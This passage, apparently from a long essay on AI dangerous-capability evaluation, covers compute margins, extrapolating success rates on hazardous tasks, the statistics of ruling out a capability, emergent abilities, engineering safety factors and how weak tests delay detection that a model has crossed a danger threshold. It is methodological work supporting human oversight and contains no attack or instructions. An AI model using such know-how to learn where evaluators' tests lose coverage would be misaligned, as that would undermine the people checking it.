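- with the high margin (4.5 OOM), a score of 91%

If danger begins at 50%, the model passes with the low margin but not with the other two. The result also depends on the choice of curve. A straight line through the percentages themselves predicts only 26% for the middle margin, so the model would pass there too. Neither line would fit a task on which success appears suddenly.

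*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) shows that such a fit can work well over a short distance. A curve fitted to the benchmark accuracy of models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP predicted the accuracy of held-out models with up to 6.7 times more compute, with an average error below 3 percentage points. But 6.7 times is only 0.83 OOM, half of the low margin. The middle margin requires extrapolating by a compute multiple 150 times larger than the study tested.

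The researchers also excluded runs that scored less than 5 percentage points above chance, because those results were too noisy. Safety evaluators often have mostly results like these. If every model in the family fails a hazardous task, they have no trend to fit.

The starting score is also uncertain. If the largest model's 12% comes from 100 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 20%. Starting from 20%, the predicted score at the low margin rises from 41% to 56%, and the model no longer passes.

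A score of zero is uncertain too. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the claim that a model can't do something as a statistical test against a maximum acceptable success rate *q*. If the model fails *n* independent attempts in a row, the evaluator can rule out a rate of *q* or higher with 95% confidence when

$$(1-q)^n \le 0.05$$

Ruling out a 10% success rate takes 29 failures, and ruling out 1% takes 299. At $1,000 per attempt, these cost $29,000 and $299,000 for a single task. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a procedure that checks the results as they come in and needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. They find that several widely cited evaluations used too few attempts to support their negative conclusions.

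Anthropic's 2023 rule used a threshold of one success in ten tries. The company expected a model with a 10% success rate to be easy to improve, but such a model fails all ten tries 35% of the time. A compute margin corrects this only if the evaluator applies it to the upper end of the plausible range of success rates, rather than to the observed rate of zero.

### Buying a preview

An evaluator can also spend far more than usual on a few tasks. Brown calls large-scale inference "a window into the future" because a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. That 10,000-fold fall would be more than ten times as fast as the steepest trend Epoch AI found, but expensive runs can also preview future capabilities if prices fall more slowly.

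If the evaluator spends $1 million on one task, the test matches the misuser's budget and there is no shortfall for that task. With the middle case's cap of 2 OOM, the result would also show roughly what a model with 100 times more training compute might do for $1,000. Since the current model already has known safeguards, the developer could learn about the capability before training a successor and use the time to prepare.

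A success in the preview is strong evidence, because the current model can already do the task for that price. A failure is weaker evidence that the successor will fail, because more training adds knowledge and reliability that extra inference may not replace. The high cost also limits the number of runs. At $1 million per attempt, ruling out even a 10% success rate on one task would cost $29 million.

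### Projecting the score directly

Brown's main proposal is for developers to plot performance against inference compute, run the test as far as they can afford, and project the curve to the budget of a realistic misuser. This calculation leaves out training compute. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, Brown also asks for safety frameworks to account for such high budgets. Brown told No Priors that there had been little research on these projections so far.

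This removes the exchange rate and the need to imagine a model that doesn't exist. An outside evaluator can do the calculation without knowing how much compute the developer used for training. The calculation still includes the shortfall, the price fall, the point at which the curve flattens and the gain from later scaffolds.

AISI's illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million shows how a projection works and where it becomes uncertain:

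| Tokens | Straight line in percentage points | Straight line on the Rasch scale |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million (measured) | 30% | 30% |
| 500 million | 48% | 66% |
| 5 billion | 66% | 90% |

Both lines pass through the same two measurements, but they differ by 18 points after one further OOM. Neither allows for a plateau like the one Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached on The Last Ones after its early progress. Evaluators can check their method on data they already have by fitting the curve up to 5 million tokens and comparing its prediction for 50 million with the measured result.

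Projections are more reliable for an average over many tasks than for a single task, but a misuser may need to complete only one. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models solved 8% of cyber tasks only with between 10 and 50 million tokens. A test that ended at 10 million would show no successes on those tasks, so there would be no trend to project.

Very long runs also raise a timing problem. In a lecture, Brown imagines models that operate for months and points out that the only way to be sure what one can do after a month is to run it for a month. By then, the developer may want to release the next model.

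When a model succeeds at least sometimes and its curve covers several orders of magnitude of inference compute, a direct projection seems better than a compute margin because it uses measurements of the hazardous task itself and needs no conversion based on other tasks. A margin is more useful when the score is zero at every feasible budget but a stronger model is available for comparison, or when a developer has to decide how early in training to start testing. Goemans and colleagues consider forecasting especially promising for gains from inference compute and less so for gains from scaffolds, which follow a less regular trend. They also warn that it is currently difficult to base safety decisions on such forecasts.

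### Testing at the largest deployed budget

Another proposal, from Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* (presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026), would make most of the calculation unnecessary. Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget that a user can set for each call to the model, and evaluators would run dangerous-capability tests at that maximum. Auditors could check the declared limit using signed technical specifications and logs.

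If a provider could hold every user to the tested budget for a whole task, *s* and *p* would both be zero and the margin would shrink to *g*. A limit on each call wouldn't do this. Caparelli Piochi notes that an agent may make hundreds of calls during one task, each with long reasoning. A limit of 64,000 tokens per call would still allow about 51 million tokens over 800 calls. The provider would have to limit total use and recognise customers who divide a task among several accounts.

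Testing at the maximum also takes time and access that outside evaluators often lack. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that they sometimes get days instead of weeks to test a model before its release. Many share a single access point with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits, and larger tests need ever more compute. Evaluators under these limits have to extrapolate even when the rules call for a full test.

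For models with published weights, the proposal calls only for disclosure in the model's documentation, because no provider controls how long a user runs them. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what an actor with given resources could get out of the model over a given time, a standard that also covers these models. The evaluator would then have to name the actor, the budget and the period, which together determine *s* and much of *p*. If the actor were a misuser with $1 million, the evaluator would still need either to test the open model at that budget or to estimate *S*.

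## Whether a compute margin misleads when danger begins at a threshold

A compute margin is hardest to interpret for a threshold capability, which becomes dangerous only at a certain level of success. Slightly better fraudulent emails do slightly more damage, but an attack on a network that stops one step short of the protected data may do almost none. If success on such a task rises steeply at an unknown point, a margin of 2 or 3 orders of magnitude is weak evidence of whether the danger is near.

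### One margin on three curves

Suppose that a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts at a hazardous task, and that a misuser's advantages are worth 2 OOM of training compute. If success follows an S-shaped logistic curve, as the Rasch model assumes, the success rate *p* with a margin of *M* OOM satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} + cM$$

The left side is the log-odds of success, and *c* is how much the log-odds rise per OOM.

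| Rise in log-odds per OOM (*c*) | Success after 2 OOM | Distance from 1% to 50% | Distance from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 4.6 OOM | 4.4 OOM |
| 2 | 36% | 2.3 OOM | 2.2 OOM |
| 4 | 97% | 1.1 OOM | 1.1 OOM |

With the same margin, the model either fails or succeeds nearly every time, depending on *c*. The three margins in the worked calculation ranged from 1.7 to 4.5 OOM, a spread more than twice as wide as the steepest curve's rise from 10% to 90%.

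An evaluator could try to estimate *c* from a weaker model, but weak models rarely succeed. A model with a tenth of the training compute would succeed about once in 270 attempts on the gentlest curve and once in 5,400 on the steepest, so a test of 100 attempts would probably record no successes on either curve.

The success rate at which danger begins may also be unknown. A 1% success rate may already be dangerous if someone misusing the model can easily retry and check the results, but probably not if one failed attempt alerts the defenders.

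### How many small steps make a steep curve

A task with many steps can have a steep curve even if the model improves gradually. In the earlier ten-step example, a model that got each step right 80% of the time completed the whole task in 11% of attempts. At 95% per step, it would complete 60%. For *n* independent steps with success rate *p*, the log-odds of the whole task rise faster than those of a single step by a factor of

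$$\frac{n(1-p)}{1-p^n}$$

For ten steps, this factor is 5 when *p* is 50%, 2.2 at 80% and 1.2 at 95%. The curve is therefore steepest when the model almost never completes the task, which is also when the evaluator has the least data.

If the task had ten steps, the model in the first example, with its 1% success rate, would get each step right 63% of the time. If the log-odds of each step rise by one unit per OOM, 2 OOM raises the success rate to 93% per step and 47% overall. The table's first row gives only 7% because there the log-odds of the whole task rise at that rate. An evaluator who scores each step separately can measure the gradual improvement before the overall score moves. The calculation probably overstates how steeply the overall score rises for agents that can notice a failed step and repeat it.

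### Evidence on sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. In one of their many examples, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then did much better. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suggested that its design might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a broadly similar design, later beat chance using about five times Chinchilla's training compute and eight times GPT-3's. A margin of 1 OOM would have covered both gaps, but the earlier scores gave no sign that a margin was needed.

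The benefit of extra inference can also appear suddenly as training compute increases. In one set of experiments that Wei and colleagues cite, chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. An evaluator who measured the exchange rate for this technique on models trained with less compute would have found no benefit to convert into training compute.

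Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method creates most of these jumps. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, it gets all *L* tokens of an answer right with probability about *p*ᴸ, the same formula as for the chain of steps. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. With partial credit for arithmetic, the performance of GPT-3 models rose smoothly with size. Larger test sets also revealed occasional successes by small models where earlier tests had recorded none.

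This helps an evaluator predict a jump but doesn't make the danger gradual. An exploit that is 90% correct may not run, so all-or-nothing scoring is often the right measure of harm.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. They found that loss improved on six BIG-Bench tasks while accuracy stayed near chance. They thought the explanation was incomplete, partly because some jumps occurred on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose a category. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, also finds that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others.

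Chance in training explains some of the remaining jumps. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) trained small models to add numbers, using hundreds of random starting points. At some sizes, the models split into a group that could add longer numbers than they had trained on and a group that couldn't. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, but the most common result jumped. The split remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error. They found a similar split when they reset the last layer of a language model with 0.5 billion weights 80 times and trained the model further each time.

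Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, saw the same randomness during training. They followed models with 14 to 410 million weights, ten at each size. Abilities appeared abruptly and at different times, though earlier on average in larger models. They then took some attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens a model draws on, from a snapshot that had just learned a task and imposed them on the previous snapshot. This recovered most of the missing performance, so a model that fails a test can be very close to passing it.

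Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). For about 90% of the questions in a science set, the probability a model gave to the correct answer tracked training compute closely. When the researchers measured that probability relative to the listed wrong answers, the share fell to 40%, because the probabilities of the wrong answers also change with scale. Scoring that gave credit for partial confidence did not restore the trend.

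Researchers disagree about how often such problems occur. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found that only 18 (39%) improved predictably as pre-training loss fell. On others, scores got worse, moved up and down, or jumped. The pattern could also depend on the experimental set-up. Scores on one question-answering test rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's.

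*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* is more optimistic. Besides its own fits, it cites OpenAI's use of models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute to forecast GPT-4's average performance on a programming benchmark. That gap is 3 OOM, the same as the middle margin in the worked calculation. But performance on individual problems did not always improve with scale.

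These studies used ordinary benchmarks or artificial tasks, often with small models, so they don't show how common jumps are among dangerous capabilities. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) suggests one way to get more warning. On some tests, opposite trends on easy and hard questions cancel out before a jump, so plotting the two groups separately may reveal a change that the average hides.

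### Checking a margin against the next model

The best defence of a compute margin is that others can check it. In the earlier example of three models from one family, the largest scored 12%, and the log-odds rose by about 0.95 per OOM of training compute. At that rate, a successor with ten times the training compute would score 26%. If it scores 60% instead, the log-odds actually rose by 2.4, and a danger level of 50% was 0.8 OOM above the largest model rather than 2.1. The evaluator can then correct *c* and recalculate the margin.

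Such a check may come too late if the new model has already crossed the threshold, but frequent tests reduce this risk. At Anthropic's old fourfold interval, even the steepest curve in the table would give success rates of 1%, 10% and 56% in successive tests, and the 10% result would be a clear warning. The gentlest curve would give 1%, 1.8% and 3.3%. A jump like the one on Word in Context could still fall between two tests.

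### The comparison with engineering

Engineers have long relied on coarse safety factors. US rules require an aircraft's structure to withstand 1.5 times the largest load its designers expect in service. In *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, Zipay, Modlin and Larsen find no single origin for this figure. Designers in the early 1920s used a nominal factor of 2. The US Army Air Corps introduced 1.5 in 1930 and made it a formal design requirement in 1934, after observing that aircraft built to roughly that standard flew safely.

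Anthropic's factor of six also began without a precise derivation, but it had no comparable record of tests and failures behind it. Engineers can test materials until they break, and they have learned from decades of flights, including rare cases in which airliners broke up in storms. *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, by Larsen and Raju, describes how the writers of building codes calibrated their factors to match the reliability of existing structures. Evaluators have few such failures to learn from, meaning cases where a misuser did something that a test and its margin had ruled out. They can't create these failures safely, and a misuser, unlike a storm, can look for the weakest point.

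Evaluators can calibrate a margin on harmless tasks. Suppose an evaluator sets margins meant to be large enough 90% of the time, then runs 20 independent tasks at the full budget. About two results should exceed their margins. If six do, the margins are almost certainly too small, since a correct method would produce six or more only about 1% of the time.

Zipay and colleagues also stress that the factor of 1.5 allows for unexpected loads and small variations in the thickness of parts, but not for faulty analysis, poor design or manufacturing mistakes. By the same standard, evaluators shouldn't use a compute margin to make up for a poor scaffold or a test that omits basic elicitation. They should fix those problems before adding the margin.

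The threshold problem has an engineering counterpart. Larsen and Raju note that when stress doesn't rise in proportion to load, as in a structure that has already buckled, a margin measured in load generally differs from one measured in stress. Engineers can often calculate or test how stress depends on load, but an evaluator may not know how success depends on compute.

A closer parallel is the uncertainty factor that spacecraft engineers apply to early load estimates. They usually start with at least 1.5, reduce it as the design matures, and can drop it once they have built the structure and verified their models. Larsen and Raju call the practice "empirical, arbitrary" and say it adds weight. Evaluators could likewise shrink a compute margin as they measure the exchange rate and the saturation point.

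An arbitrary factor can still be useful. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, argue that engineers need safety factors for dangers they can't assign meaningful probabilities to. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, treat such factors as ways to make decisions rather than as standards of what is right. On this view, a developer can reasonably use a margin to decide when to add safeguards, but meeting the margin doesn't prove that the model is safe.

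### How weak tests delay detection

If tests underestimate a model, its developer may not notice for some time that it has crossed a threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, offer a mathematical model of this delay. They place danger on a single scale, where *yₜ* is the true level at time *t* and the estimate is the highest level at which any test detects danger. They assume no false alarms, so the estimate never exceeds the true level. If the tests detect danger at a rate *r*(*u*) around level *u*, the chance of having missed a threshold *y*\* is

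$$P(\text{missed}) = \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

In their illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and danger rises by one level per time step. Detection rates of 2 for strong tests and 0.5 for weak ones reproduce the results. When evaluators notice the crossing, they are on average 0.5 steps late with strong tests and 1.5 steps late with weak ones. The table shows the chance that they still haven't noticed when danger reaches level 10.

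| Coverage | Strong tests | Weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same detection rate at every level | almost zero | just under 10% |
| Rate falls to 0.1 above level 6 | about 10% | 40% |
| Same fall, with the threshold set above level 6 | over 80% | over 80% |

A small token budget can cause the same loss of coverage. On The Last Ones, for example, a cap of 10 million tokens would reduce the detection rate to zero.

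A fixed margin corrects only part of this error. With weak tests whose rate falls to 0.1 above level 6, the average estimate is 1.9 levels too low when the true level is 6 and 4.6 levels too low when it is 10. A two-level margin would roughly correct the first error but cover less than half of the second. An S-shaped rise in danger makes this problem worse, because a model can move from the well-tested range to the poorly tested one in a single generation.

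Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the testing budget between dangers close to those of current models and more severe ones. In their example, when tests are strong, concentrating on levels well beyond the threshold adds about one step to the delay, and evaluators can no longer follow the trend leading up to the threshold. The model is useful for comparing strategies, but Bova and colleagues acknowledge that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and that detection rates are hard to infer from real evaluations.

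### A number, a range or a curve

A developer can report a single margin, a range of margins or the full curve of scores against inference budget. A single number is easiest to put into a rule, such as one that requires added safeguards if a model comes within a factor of 1,000 of a danger level, but it can look more certain than it is. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, an engineering paper, argues that a safety factor is a statistical distribution and that any single value is only a "measure of location", such as its mean or median. A developer who reports one number should therefore say which percentile it represents.

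A range shows that uncertainty, but it may not be enough to decide what to do. In the earlier three-model example, the model passed at the low end of the range but not at the high end. The developer still needs a rule for such cases, such as acting on the 90th percentile. The range should also include uncertainty about *c*, which can matter as much as the size of the margin.

A full curve requires the fewest assumptions. Readers can see whether the score was still rising when the test ended and apply their own estimate of a misuser's budget. AISI recommends reporting curves and is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra compute stops helping a model solve new tasks. It is also developing ways to forecast the results of high-compute runs from smaller ones.

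A curve is most useful when it shows scores on individual tasks as well as the average. If every task score is zero, the evaluator can still plot partial scores for individual steps.

Curves for several models can also show how the exchange rate changes. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* fits the chance *Q* that at least one of *k* attempts at a programming problem succeeds, for a model with training compute *C*:

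$$\ln(-\ln Q) = \ln A + \alpha \ln C + \beta \ln k + \delta \ln C \ln k$$

Holding *Q* constant gives the exchange rate between training compute and attempts:

$$r = \frac{\beta + \delta \ln C}{\alpha + \delta \ln k}$$

In the experiments, models with more training gained more from extra attempts, so the rate in this formula rises with training compute and falls as the number of attempts grows. The formula's average error on results outside the fitted range was less than 3 percentage points. The models had at most 17 billion weights, and the tasks were ordinary programming problems with automatic checks. For tasks like these, an evaluator could report the fitted formula with the curves so that readers could calculate a margin for any budget within the tested range.
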